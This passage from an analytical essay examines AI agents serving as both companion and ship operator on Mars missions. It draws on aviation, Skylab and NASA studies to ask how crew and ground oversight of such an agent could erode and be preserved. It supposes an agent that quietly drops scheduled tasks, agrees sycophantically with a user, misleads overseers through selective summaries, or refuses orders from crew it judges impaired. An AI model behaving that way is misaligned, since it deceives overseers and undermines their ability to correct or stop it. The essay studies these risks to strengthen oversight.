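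Captains still keep "full authority" to choose the best way to avoid a collision, so the rule gives TCAS priority over the controller but not command of the aircraft. DHMI, Turkey's airport authority, describes a case in which this worked. A controller told a Boeing 737 to climb, but TCAS advised its crew to descend. That crew and the crew of the other aircraft both followed TCAS, and the two aircraft passed 1,080 feet and 1.6 nautical miles apart.

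### How far the rule would suit an AI operator

The Tupolev crew trusted automation too little, whereas people in most of the recent advice experiments trusted it too much. The crew's mistake may still be relevant, because they kept to the first instruction they received. Near Mars, the agent's advice will almost always come first, since a reply from ground control takes up to 44 minutes plus thinking time. By then the astronauts may have taken a pump apart, and they may be as reluctant to change plans as the Tupolev's captain was. This is an inference from half a minute in one cockpit, so it needs testing.

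The captain also sided with a human voice against a device. A crew that talks to a companion every evening could be inclined to do the opposite, because the companion's voice would be more familiar than that of a remote ground control.

A general rule that crews must follow the AI would be hard to defend. TCAS deals with one kind of danger, has a long record of preventing accidents, and depends on both crews obeying it. The Boeing's pilots followed its advice correctly and died because the other crew did not, so pilots have a strong reason to comply even when they have doubts. When a crew has a coolant leak, no other ship is relying on that crew to obey the AI, and the leak may have a cause that nobody has seen before.

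The duty to inform the other party is easier to carry over. The Zurich controller repeated a fatal instruction because he did not know what TCAS had advised, and the BFU recommended sending such advice to controllers automatically. An AI operator could likewise send ground control each recommendation and the readings behind it. Ground control could mark each order with the time of the readings behind the order. If a valve failed at 14:10 and an order to open it relied on readings from 13:40, the crew would know that the controllers had not yet seen the failure. An order based on later readings would deserve much more weight, particularly if the controllers had found an error in the agent's diagnosis.

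### Skylab 4: a dispute without a strike

The last crew of Skylab, NASA's first space station, has a reputation for having gone on strike. Gerald Carr, Edward Gibson and William Pogue arrived in November 1973 and stayed for 84 days. None of them had been to space before. The previous crew had been so productive that planners gave the newcomers a schedule suited to people already used to weightlessness. The crew repeatedly asked for a lighter schedule but did not get one for several weeks.

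NASA's *The Real Story of the Skylab 4 "Strike" in Space* (2020) traces the strike story to the journalist Henry Cooper, who wrote in 1976 that the crew had stopped work for a day and done what they liked. In 1980 a Harvard Business School case study, based largely on his book, added that they had turned off the radio on 27 December and refused to talk to mission control. Cooper gave no source for the strike, and nobody interviewed the astronauts for either his book or the case study.

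The transcripts show an ordinary working day on 27 December, with medical tests, seven and a half hours of solar observations and three television broadcasts. The crew had taken the previous day off, as planned. NASA suggests that the radio story may have come from a 90-minute orbit on Christmas Day when the station was out of range. Gibson, quoted by the National Space Society, instead said that the three men sometimes took turns answering the radio, and for one orbit they all had theirs off by mistake. NASA has an interest in denying a mutiny, but the transcripts are public and all three astronauts denied it too.

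The crew and mission control did disagree over workload. On 27 December Carr asked mission control to assess the crew's performance and then discuss it. Three days later the two sides aired their grievances in three ten-minute conversations and discussed protecting days off, leaving more time between tasks and no longer splitting exercise periods. After that there were no more incidents over the schedule, and the crew got much more done.

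An incident on the first evening may help to explain why this took six weeks. Pogue vomited, and Carr and Gibson decided to report only that he felt sick, because Gibson feared that the doctors would overreact. They had forgotten that a tape recorder was running. Controllers read the transcript the next day, and the head of the astronaut office, Alan Shepard, reprimanded the crew over the public radio channel. American Spacecraft's *The Last Mission*, a copy of NASA's official history, says that it is unclear how much the incident contributed to later problems, but that it made Carr more reluctant to admit that his crew could not keep up. Because the press could listen to the main channel, the crew described many of their difficulties to the recorder instead, and controllers could not read the transcripts for nearly a day.

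An AI agent that tracked how long each task took could have shown early on that the schedule was unrealistic, but that might not have been enough, because the crew needed someone with the authority to change it. Flight director Neil Hutchinson admitted to reporters in the first week that planners had underestimated the work, yet the heavy schedule continued.

In such a dispute, ground control might expect a dual-role agent to keep the crew on schedule while the crew complained to it about exhaustion. If it quietly dropped tasks, ground control would plan the next week on false information. The crew might come to see it as a supervisor if it insisted on every task, or as an informer if it passed on their complaints. It could at least give both sides the same record of how long tasks took, with private remarks left out.

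Skylab's crew was also able to settle most of the dispute in half an hour of conversation, which a Mars crew could not do. At Mars's greatest distance from Earth, ten consecutive questions and answers would take more than seven hours, even if everyone replied immediately. A Mars crew would need rules for changing the schedule in place before it was too tired to argue for them.

### Command as the delay grows

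The 2017 edition of NASA's human-rating requirements (NPR 8705.2C) calls for crews to be able to override automation manually, provided that switching to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe. It also calls for people outside the vehicle to be able to control it remotely where the mission or safety requires it. A spacecraft can meet both requirements without settling whose command prevails when the crew and the remote operators disagree. Under NASA's ethical guidelines for AI, developers must disclose when and how a system uses AI, and the system's decisions must be explainable.

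Under Wu's scheme, work moves to the crew as the communication delay grows. Ground control keeps problem-solving longest, because engineers can still work out a repair when their answer takes most of an hour to arrive. Command is only one of the five dimensions of crew autonomy, so a crew might take charge of emergencies while ground control still sets the mission's goals.

For *Leading Autonomous Component Teams in Multiteam Systems*, Bauer, Carter and Landon interviewed 31 current and former members of NASA's mission control about this change. Roughly half wanted more automation on board. Nearly half wanted more training before launch, usually because they doubted automation could handle everything. One said that when a real vehicle breaks, it "will look nothing like what we thought". Another worried about relying too much on software, because an update had once introduced a fault despite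 years of testing.

One of them described how responsibility might be divided after a failure. The crew would shut the system down and switch to a backup, and ground control would then prepare and send a complete recovery plan. This suits the delay because the crew handles the urgent work and the larger team on the ground handles what can wait. It works only for faults where the crew can keep the system in a safe state for an hour or more.

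An AI operator would make this division less clear, because it could write a recovery plan before ground control had seen the fault. The crew would then have to decide whether to start at once or wait for a second opinion. If the backup is working and the repair is hard to undo, waiting does little harm. If the backup is also failing, the commander may have to go ahead with the AI's plan.

### What astronauts and specialists want

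For *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*, Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson (2025) interviewed three astronauts, who had spent roughly 900 days in space between them, and 12 engineers, instructors and scientists. Each interview lasted about half an hour. Reliability was a constant concern. One engineer wanted an assistant that works "ten times out of ten", and another called the performance of earlier systems "consistently terrible".

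An instructor expected space station crews to keep preferring the person in mission control who talks to them, because they have trained together and can talk without delay. Another instructor thought that crews on Mars would probably need an assistant. One of the astronauts wanted local control so that he could change the information in his visor without asking mission control. We can't tell from this small request whether he would want the crew to overrule mission control about a repair.

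Most interviewees preferred a neutral, logical assistant, especially in an emergency. Several found imitations of human feeling unnerving, and one said it would feel wrong for an assistant to read his heart rate and then talk to him calmly. But Bensch and colleagues quote only engineers and a scientist on this point. The quotes from astronauts are about displays, maps and control, so the interviews provide little evidence about whether astronauts would want a companion.

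Bensch and colleagues mainly recommend what they call adaptable automation, in which the astronaut decides how much the assistant does. They would also allow some adaptive automation, in which the system changes its own behaviour according to what it infers about the user, provided that the astronaut can see what the system is doing and override it. For example, an adaptive companion might detect that a crew member is tired and simplify her instructions. If it did so without telling her, she might not realise that it had left out a step.

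For her doctoral thesis, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) surveyed a larger group, sending a questionnaire to 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its analog astronaut office. Twenty-seven began it and 25 finished. About 17 of the 27 were analog astronauts, and only eight had flown in space.

Respondents answered questions about life support, routine checks, a faulty carbon dioxide scrubber and a punctured hull. None favoured fully autonomous AI, and nearly all thought a human should always be able to override it. They demanded more reliability in worse scenarios, and in one scenario 92% wanted the AI to be free of errors at least 99% of the time. Up to 84% wanted its decisions to be fully explainable. All of them wanted to take part in developing and training a system they would have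 to use.

Anderson calculates a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which covers chance but not the possibility that people with strong views about AI were more likely to reply. The preference for human override is so lopsided that it probably holds among astronauts generally. However, it is less informative than it looks, because respondents could agree to an override without saying which human should have it or whether they would accept a slower response to a hull puncture in return.

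Some of their written comments were more nuanced. One person would be more comfortable with an AI that could be shown to outperform people, even if it could not explain every decision. Another said the acceptable risk depended on whether the AI could cause injury or permanent damage faster than a human could prevent it. This is a better question than whether an override exists, because an override only helps if someone has time to use it.

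### When crew members disagree

Crews do not always agree on who leads them. *Leading the Crew to Mars* (Lungeanu, DeChurch and colleagues, 2025) studied 13 crews in NASA's HERA habitat. Members were most likely to see the appointed commander as a leader, but the commander often shared the role. Five crews went through a period when members recognised no single leader, most often in the last quarter of the mission.

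An agent could easily become influential in such a period. Suppose the commander wants to postpone a repair and a crewmate wants to do it now. The crewmate consults the agent in private, says he is sure the pump is failing, and then tells the others that the agent agrees. They may count this as a second vote. But language models tend to agree with beliefs that users express, especially models trained to be warm, so the agent may only have repeated his opinion. The commander might have got the opposite answer by telling the agent that the repair could wait.

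The two of them could put the question to the agent together, in neutral words, and look at the readings it used. The agent should also give everyone the same technical answer, however close it is to any of them. Still, a commander who knows that a crewmate talks to the agent for an hour every night may suspect it of taking sides even when it has not.

It would also be a mistake to dismiss an argument because it came from the agent. In the Tupolev, the one person with no official role pointed out the correct advice, and his colleagues carried on without discussing it. A commander with the final say should still have to hear the objection.

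### A confidence before a spacewalk

An agent that is both a companion and an operator can learn something in confidence that affects its work as an operator. Suppose a crew member tells the agent one night that she has hardly slept for two weeks and feels low. Ground control then schedules her for a spacewalk in three days, and the commander asks the agent to help plan it. An agent that was only a companion would have no part in the plan, and she probably would not have confided in one that was only an operator.

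The AI companion could plan the spacewalk as though the crew member were well, but that would leave out a fact that matters to everyone's safety. It could suggest someone else without explaining why, but the commander would then be approving a plan without knowing the real reason for it. It could also tell somebody that she is unwell.

The first argument for confidentiality is that she spoke because she thought the conversation was private. If the agent reports her, she will probably stop confiding in it, and so may the others. The Skylab crew hid an illness because they feared the reaction, and being found out seems to have made them less open about other problems. She may also be able to do the spacewalk. Many people sleep badly in space, and a chatbot's impression of someone's mood is not a diagnosis. In a crew of four, a rumour that she is unfit would be hard to escape.

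However, an exhausted person can miss a step or misread a gauge, and her partner outside the ship would be relying on her without having agreed to take that risk. She may also need treatment, and poor sleep may have affected her judgement of her own condition. The commander could change the schedule immediately, but also has power over her daily work and lives a few metres away. The flight surgeon on Earth is better qualified and more distant. With three days to go, an hour's delay in consulting the surgeon would not matter.

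Whether automatic reporting helps the surgeon learn of more problems depends on how many crew members still confide in the agent. Suppose ten crew members on different missions have serious sleep problems. If the agent promises confidentiality, eight tell it, and it persuades four of them to see the surgeon. If it reports automatically, only three tell it, so the surgeon learns of three cases. If five still told it, the surgeon would learn of five. These numbers are invented, and a trial would need to measure the real ones. Automatic reporting uncovers more cases only if more people confide under it than would both confide in private and let the agent persuade them to seek help.

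Rules agreed before launch would at least let crew members know what they risked by talking to the agent. The crew might agree that ordinary conversations stay private, but that the agent must act if it has good reason to think someone is unfit for a dangerous task. It would first tell the person and give her a day to contact the surgeon herself. If she did not, it would tell the surgeon only that she needed a check. The surgeon would judge her fitness, and the commander would learn only the result.

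Even with such rules, someone has to define "unfit", and a crew member who agreed to the rule on Earth may feel betrayed by it a year later. But setting the rules during the mission would be worse. American Spacecraft's *The First Mission* reports that NASA officials were still arguing during the first Skylab mission about whether astronauts could speak privately to the ground about medical and operational problems. The public affairs chief feared that private talks would harm relations with the press, while the spaceflight office thought that forbidding them could endanger the mission.

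The crew could also make the companion's secret less important. If the surgeon asked everyone the same questions about sleep and mood before every spacewalk, and looked at the same sleep records, the surgeon would have a good chance of finding the problem without the companion. The software that plans spacewalks could then work without access to private conversations. The crew member might still lie to the surgeon, so the companion could face the same dilemma again, but less often.

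### Emergencies and mistaken humans

Some emergencies happen too fast for human override to be a sufficient safeguard. The Boeing's captain began to respond about two seconds after TCAS advised him to descend, and the aircraft took another 12 seconds to reach the advised rate of descent. The investigators thought he had done well. If a pressure surge will burst a pipe in half a second, a valve that waits for human approval will close too late.

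For events that fast, people have to exercise control beforehand by deciding which actions the software may take without asking, testing those actions, and keeping the ability to withdraw permission. They can also reverse some actions afterwards, such as closing a valve or switching to a backup pump. Simple, well-tested software may be better than a conversational agent for these jobs because it does the same thing every time.

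Some decisions must be made fast and cannot be undone. If a small meteoroid punctures a module, closing the hatch at once could save three people and trap the fourth. Requiring the agent to wait for the commander could kill everyone, but forbidding it to wait could kill one person who might have got out in ten seconds. The crew and ground control would have to settle this before launch, and whoever is in the module should know what they decided.

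In slower emergencies, the difficulty is that the human may be wrong. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice but also left the final decision on following it to the captain, who decided wrongly. A crew member may also be ill, exhausted or confused after months of weightlessness. Anderson describes a study at NASA's Johnson Space Center that is examining how changes in balance and thinking affect astronauts' ability to take manual control during a simulated lunar landing.

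Requiring a second person to approve an override would prevent some mistakes and cause others. Suppose crew members try to override the agent 100 times, and are right 90 times and wrong 10. If the second person blocks eight of the wrong attempts and nine of the right ones, the requirement prevents eight errors and causes nine. It could still be worthwhile for opening an outer hatch, where a single error may be fatal, but not for turning up a heater. The second person may also be asleep or outside the ship.

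Letting the agent refuse orders from someone it considers impaired would be more dangerous. Its judgment of that person would be final, and a faulty agent could lock out the people trying to correct it. It would also be drawing on what crew members had told it in private. It would be safer to let any one crew member stop the agent, and to require two people for the few commands that could destroy the ship. The air, power and heating must then keep running on conventional software when the agent is stopped, or the crew will not dare to stop it.

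## How human oversight could weaken over a mission

Human oversight of an onboard agent could weaken during a long mission even if nobody intended it and the agent performed as well as before. The crew would ask Earth fewer questions because the agent answers sooner. They would check its advice less because it had nearly always been right. After a year they might be out of practice at diagnosing faults, and ground control might know the ship mainly through reports that the agent drafted. Stopping the agent could also become harder because the crew would lose a companion.

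Nobody has observed this whole sequence. Researchers have seen parts of it in different groups of people, and the evidence is thinnest for the last two steps.

| Step | What researchers have observed | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Ground control hears less** | Isolated crews contact it less as months pass | That an agent speeds this up |
| **The crew checks less** | Students often follow wrong advice from an adviser with a good record | The same in trained crews over months |
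| **Skills fade** | Unpractised skills decline; people do worse just after losing AI help | A lasting loss that AI caused |
| **Both sides rely on the agent's summaries** | Astronauts and controllers agreed around one diagnostic program | Whether they would notice a bad summary |
| **Stopping the agent costs the crew a companion** | App users grieve for altered or closed companions | That attachment delays a shutdown |

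### Less contact and less checking

Crews such as SIRIUS-19's already drift away from ground control, and Grace's *Investigating the Impact of Communication Delay on Mission Control* describes how this drift can reinforce itself. Grace examined data from the space station and from analog missions with delays of up to 20 minutes. The delay made it harder for mission control to understand what the crew needed, so its support became less consistent and less accurate. Crews then relied on mission control less, partly because it was not always the most efficient source of help.

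A Mars crew would also have little time to check an agent's work. NASA's *Expanding the Human Factors Toolbox* (2025) describes a model of a nine-month flight to Mars in which the crew takes over work that ground control does now. The model predicted that more than six people would be needed to work as many hours as a four-person space station mission. A crew of four would have to drop some tasks, and could easily stop checking an agent that is usually right.

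The agent's good record would come mostly from ordinary problems. According to Vera, the space station has averaged 29 alarms a year that require immediate action by the crew or the ground. At that rate, a crew would hear about 68 in 850 days, but only about four faults would need an urgent diagnosis. The agent could handle dozens of alarms correctly before it encountered a fault that was hard to explain.

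### Whether skills fade when an AI does the work

An override is of little use to a crew that no longer knows what to do instead. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested what happens when AI help stops. In their first experiment, one group worked on 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and a control group worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

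That first gap is probably too large. The researchers left out people who had solved fewer than three practice problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could reach three by asking the AI. As a result, the control group lost 43 of its 163 members and the AI group only six of 191. In a second experiment, the researchers judged ability from a test taken before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipped problems could then have been chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 76% against 89%, and more skipping in the AI group.

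These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the test followed immediately. The control group had just spent the session practising, so part of the gap reflects practice the AI users missed rather than skill they lost. Astronauts would start with years of training. The tendency to give up may be more relevant to them, since a crew that has lost its agent may have to work on one fault for days.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews this and similar research and concludes that these studies do not establish lasting skill loss. It also cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI help improved immediate performance and the researchers detected no later decline.

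How people use the AI seems to matter. In Liu's second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in people who played board-game puzzles with an AI coach and then without it. People who thought aloud to the coach tended to play better afterwards (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked it for the solution tended to play worse (−0.22). In both studies people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may already have been less able or less interested.

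A dual-role agent would make it very easy to ask for answers. A crew member already chatting with it over breakfast could add a question about the water recycler with almost no effort. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people requested more help when it was easier to request, and that those who requested it did worse once it was no longer available.

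Two studies disagree about doctors who have used AI for months in their ordinary work to look for growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, describes research by Budzyń and colleagues on 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In the three months before an AI tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of examinations without AI. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of examinations without AI. But the study had no control group, and the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

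*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after they used an AI tool, over 5,013 examinations. The seven less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more in 31.9% of examinations before they had the tool, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The apparent lasting gain almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. The six experienced doctors stayed between 26.7% and 28.3% throughout, so on average neither group measurably gained or lost skill.

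The Norwegian trial has the better design, but it may understate the risk to a crew. The tool did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. All the doctors also kept doing the examinations themselves, whereas a crew whose agent diagnoses every fault might go for months without diagnosing one.

Skills fade without practice, whether or not an AI is involved. Bruguera, Fink and colleagues had people in Antarctica fly simulated spacecraft dockings. They performed satisfactorily with monthly refreshers but became unreliable with three-month gaps, and isolation and thin air made the loss worse. A Mars ship might not have thin air, but its crew would be away for longer. *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing* cites a study of medical students whose resuscitation score fell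 from 90% a month after training to 62% at 30 months, roughly the length of a Mars mission.

Training before launch can't easily make up for this. Space station crews train for about ten months for every month in orbit, according to Wu. At that ratio, an 850-day mission would need about 23 years of training, but flight operations experts think planners should consider two years at most. *Paving the way to better understand the effects of prolonged spaceflight* also questions whether crews can retain everything from training on Earth, and proposes lessons on board that adapt to each astronaut.

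Ground controllers could lose skill as well. *Information Systems for Crew-Led Operations Beyond Low-Earth Orbit*, by McTigue, Panontin and colleagues, reports that space station flight controllers train for an average of two years before they qualify, and that those on duty have about 12 years of relevant experience. Controllers gain that experience by working on problems, so they would gain less of it if they spent a mission approving an agent's diagnoses. Some of the most experienced would also retire or change jobs before the crew came home.

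### Two approvals from one summary

In 2012, NASA tested tools to help a crew and ground control work together despite communication delays. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes how astronauts and flight controllers worked through a two-hour schedule in a mock spacecraft, mostly with one-way delays of 50 seconds or five minutes. In some runs they had only voice calls and static documents. In others they also had text messages, a shared display that tracked each step of a procedure, and a program that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do.

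People found it easier to coordinate with the tools and spent less time talking. One controller wrote that the diagnostic program was so useful that "there was little need for us to do anything other than concur". A crew member had already finished the recommended procedure when the ground confirmed it was the right one. Another participant wrote that the crew and mission control had reached agreement through the program.

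This saved everyone time if the program was right. If it was wrong, the controllers might well have approved the repair anyway, after it was too late to stop it, and the mission's records would still have shown that two groups of people agreed.

A conversational agent could make the crew's and controllers' information even more alike. It might draft the daily report to Earth, shorten Earth's reply for a busy commander, and remind both of what happened last month. Its summaries could mislead them without containing anything false. If an account of a pump failure left out one temperature reading that did not fit, neither the commander nor the controllers would know to ask about it.

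By this stage the crew would have two reasons not to switch the agent off. Someone might miss it badly, as users of companion apps have when a company withdrew one, and the crew might doubt that they could run the ship without it. Only the second reason would apply to an agent that ran the ship but wasn't a companion, so combining the two roles would make the agent harder to switch off. A commander could postpone an inspection for a week to spare a crewmate, then find a reason to postpone it again. But this is a guess about behaviour that nobody has tested, and a crew that valued the agent might equally want engineers to repair it quickly.

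### Which decisions ground control could still review

How much ground control can check depends on how long a decision can wait. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin et al., 2023) examines how communication delay would have affected real incidents.

Even a short communication delay would have prevented some corrections from the ground. During Apollo 16, ground control noticed loose straps on an astronaut's tool harness and told his partner to secure them before they snagged. With a delay of six seconds each way, the warning might have come too late. On Apollo 13, controllers thought a fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar module and save navigation data, but transferring the data normally took about 20 minutes. Controllers shortened the procedure as they read it out, while three astronauts asked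 questions and repeated the steps back.

A 2013 failure on the space station is the best example for a Mars flight. A pump in one of the station's two cooling loops shut down because the fluid was too cold, and critical equipment was at risk of overheating. A controller immediately began to restart the pump while others decided what to switch off. Half an hour later the loop was still too cold, so the team started testing a valve, and engineers searched manufacturing records that existed only on the ground. The investigation took 12 days, with people working around the clock, and ended with a spacewalk to replace the pump module.

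Parisi and colleagues replayed the first two hours on paper with a one-way delay of 20 minutes. Four astronauts would face about 30 alarms. Two would restart the pump, one doing the work and one watching for mistakes, while the remaining two decided which systems to shut down. They would have restarted the pump, seen that this had not worked and begun to test the valve before the first reply from Earth could arrive.

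With a round trip of 40 minutes, ground control could review some of the decisions in these incidents but not others:

| Decision | How long it could wait | Review from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| **Secure a loose strap (Apollo 16)** | Seconds | Too late |
| **Save navigation data (Apollo 13)** | About 18 minutes | Too late |
| **Restart the cooling pump (2013)** | Hardly at all | Only afterwards |
| **Choose systems to shut down (2013)** | Minutes for some, longer for others | The later choices |
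| **Find out why the loop stayed cold (2013)** | Hours to days | Yes, after the crew's first tests |
| **Replace the pump module (2013)** | 12 days | Yes |

Ground control would therefore still make the slow decisions, but fast decisions made on board could make those harder to get right. McTigue and colleagues describe a training exercise in which novice controllers put off rebooting a computer that relayed sensor data, and instructors then simulated an ammonia leak. Without that data, the trainees could not tell which cooling loop was leaking, so they had to empty both, which would have damaged the station beyond repair and probably not saved the crew. Similarly, an agent that gave a wrong diagnosis in the first few minutes could lead a crew to switch off the sensors that engineers on Earth needed to find the mistake.

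The replay also shows that all four astronauts already have a job, so nobody would be free to check the agent. The crew could free one person by letting the agent watch for mistakes during the restart, but they would then lose a human check during the 40 minutes when Earth could not provide one.

NASA estimates from the space station's history that a flight to Mars would have a more than 99% chance of at least one unforeseen, fast-acting failure that could kill the crew or end the mission. Even if crews responded successfully 98% of the time, the estimated chance of losing the crew or the mission would be above 1%. Of the success rates NASA tried, only 99.985% brought that chance below 0.1%. That rate allows three failures in 20,000 attempts, and no one could demonstrate it from a handful of missions, with or without an AI agent.

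### An invented example of errors getting through

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations early in a mission and 1,000 more a year later, and is wrong 2% of the time in both periods (these figures are invented). By the later period, the crew and ground control have become less careful, and ground control reviews fewer decisions in time.

| | Early in the mission | A year later |
|---|---|---|
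| **Wrong recommendations** | 20 | 20 |
| **Errors the crew catches** | 14 (70%) | 6 (30%) |
| **Errors left** | 6 | 14 |
| **Errors ground control reviews in time** | 3.6 (60% of those left) | 5.6 (40%) |
| **Errors ground control catches** | 2.9 (80% of those reviewed) | 2.8 (50%) |
| **Errors that get through** | **3.1** | **11.2** |

The number of agent errors that get through per 1,000 decisions is 1,000 × *p* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r* × *g*), where *p* is the agent's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the crew catches, *r* is the share of decisions ground control reviews in time, and *g* is the share of errors it catches in those reviews. Suppose the agent makes 20 errors per 1,000 decisions throughout the mission. If the crew catches 70% of them early on and ground control catches 48% of the rest, about 3 reach the ship. If those shares fall to 30% and 20% a year later, about 11 do,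 more than three times as many, even though the agent's error rate hasn't changed.

Ground control might not notice that oversight is weakening. The crew's carelessness leaves more errors for ground control to find, so it still catches about three in each period, and a controller tallying them would see almost no change.

Most of the deterioration in this example comes from the crew. If only the crew's rate fell, about seven errors would get through, and if only ground control's two rates fell, about five would. If the agent's error rate were 0.5%, fewer than three errors would get through even with the weaker checks, so a crew with a much better agent and poorer oversight could be safer on average. But the agent's remaining errors would probably be the subtle ones, so the 30% and 50% figures might be too optimistic.

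The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, so that ground control is as likely to catch an error the crew missed as any other error. This is unlikely even without an AI, because the errors that get past one group tend to be the difficult ones. Shared summaries make it less likely still. Suppose the crew missed three of the first six errors because the agent's summary left something out, and the controllers read the same summary. Ground control could then catch only some of the other three, and between four and five errors would get through instead of three. If a bad summary caused the crew to miss all six, ground control would catch none of them.

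Urgency could cause a similar problem. In the example, ground control reviews wrong recommendations in time as often as right ones. But an agent is probably more likely to err when a fault is unfamiliar and develops quickly, and then the review comes too late. If ground control reviewed only 30% of the early errors in time instead of 60%, four or five would again get through.

Some errors also matter more than others, which a simple count doesn't show. And checking can lead the crew to reject good advice. The agent is right 980 times in each period, so a suspicious crew that wrongly rejected 5% of those recommendations would lose the benefit of 49 of them.

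### How an agent could strengthen oversight

The same agent might improve oversight if it gave people information they would otherwise lack. In the 2012 experiment, the shared display showed controllers which step of a procedure the crew had reached, despite the delay. They didn't have to interrupt to ask, so they could talk to the crew less without losing track of its progress. The runs with the tools always came after the runs without them, so practice may explain some of the improvement in coordination. A few controllers also complained of having more to watch.

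An agent could also record things that people forget or leave out of their reports to Earth. A log of every alarm, recommendation and command would let engineers see that a filter had needed cleaning three times in a month, even if no one on board mentioned it. Equipment records like these would not raise privacy concerns, but recording private conversations would require rules that the crew agrees on before launch.

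The agent could catch human errors too. The trainees who put off rebooting the computer did not understand what they would lose by waiting. McTigue and colleagues propose displays that would show novices which functions a failure has removed and what the next-worst failure would be. An agent could explain the same things in conversation. Vera notes that people and AI fail in different ways. So each could catch mistakes the other misses, provided the person examines the problem instead of just approving an answer.

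Whether an agent strengthens or weakens oversight depends largely on where its records come from and whether anyone reads them. Ground control can check the agent's account against a log taken directly from the sensors, but a log written by the agent may repeat its mistakes. Two and a half years of either would be far too much for controllers to read in full, so they would need software to search it. If that software were a copy of the onboard agent, it might miss the same things.

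### Four ways to preserve oversight

Designers could separate the two roles, send Earth unfiltered data, have the crew practise without the agent, or let the crew stop one role without stopping the other. None of these measures has been tested with a dual-role agent.

| Design choice | Risk it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate companion and operator** | Friendship affecting technical trust; reluctance to stop the operator | Indirect | Computing power; the operator knows less about the crew |
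| **Raw data sent to ground control** | Both sides relying on one summary | One short NASA test of shared displays, and past incidents | Radio capacity and staff time |
| **Regular drills without the agent** | Loss of skill | Good for practice in general | Crew time |
| **A reduced mode** | Losing both roles at once | Almost none | More software to build and test |

If the operator and the companion were separate agents, a crew could distrust or inspect the operator without affecting the companion. It would also be easier to keep confidences out of technical records. But separation might not prevent attachment. People in Fang's trial could become dependent on ChatGPT while discussing impersonal topics, and a crew might grow fond of an operator that had kept them alive for a year. Two agents built on the same model could also make the same mistakes, so a crew member who asked the companion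 to check the operator's diagnosis might not get an independent opinion.

Running two agents also takes more computing power, which may be scarce. McTigue and colleagues note that computers able to withstand radiation often lag years or decades behind those on Earth. The Space Shuttle first flew in 1981 and got no new displays until 1998. If the ship can run only one capable model, it would be better to use it for the operator and accept a simpler companion, since a companion can get facts wrong without endangering anyone.

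Sending raw data to Earth would protect the controllers' independence from the agent, which the error example depends on. The ship would transmit measurements automatically, without letting the agent choose which ones mattered. Controllers could write down their own diagnosis before reading the agent's. The crew needs the data too. Buckland and colleagues want crews to have the resources that controllers use now, so that crews can resolve unclear steps in a procedure themselves.

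The data would be useless without people who had the time and authority to question the agent. Ground control could make someone responsible for reviewing a sample of the agent's recommendations every week, including those that seemed to work, and for telling the crew which were wrong. That would give the crew some of the feedback that Jones's students needed to recognise a bad adviser. The reviews would not help with urgent decisions, and they would have to wait whenever the Sun blocked the signal.

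Drills have the best evidence, although little of it concerns AI. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, a 2026 review, found that people who trained repeatedly kept their skills better than people who trained once. Many of its studies were short, and several had a moderate or high risk of bias. The docking experiment in Antarctica suggests monthly practice, but diagnosing a fault is a different skill and may fade at a different rate.

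In a useful drill, the crew would work from sensor readings in a simulator, with the agent unavailable for both conversation and advice. This would show whether they can still find a fault, and whether anyone finds a day without the companion unusually hard. Controllers should do the same exercise without their own AI tools. In other drills, the agent could sometimes give wrong advice. Four hours of drills a month for four people would take about 450 working hours over 850 days, a lot for a crew already short of time. Everyday habits might supplement the drills and take little time. A crew member could tell the agent what she thinks is wrong before asking for its answer, as the better players did in Li's study, though nobody has shown that the habit caused their success.

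A reduced mode would make it easier to stop the agent when something seems wrong. If the crew stopped its operator role, the companion would keep its personality and personal memories but lose access to the ship's systems. It would also have to refuse technical questions, because otherwise the crew could ask it about a coolant leak and get the same faulty diagnosis in a friendlier tone. If the crew stopped the companion role instead, perhaps because someone had come to depend on it, the operator would continue in a plain manner with only its technical records.

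Engineers would have to keep the two sets of memories separate from the start, because they could not easily sort a year of mixed conversations mid-flight. They would also have to test every combination of running and stopped parts. Even then, a computer failure could end both roles at once, so the crew would need to practise living and working without either.
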